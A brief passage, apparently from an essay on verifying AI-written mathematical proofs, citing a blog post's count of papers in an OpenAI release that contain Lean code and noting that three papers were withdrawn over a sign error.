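Programs can handle the first three, but the last needs a person. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, counted 722 papers in OpenAI's October release, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The release had already lost three papers without Lean code to a sign error. Nobody had yet systematically run the post's recommended tests for AI-written proofs on the papers that did have code.
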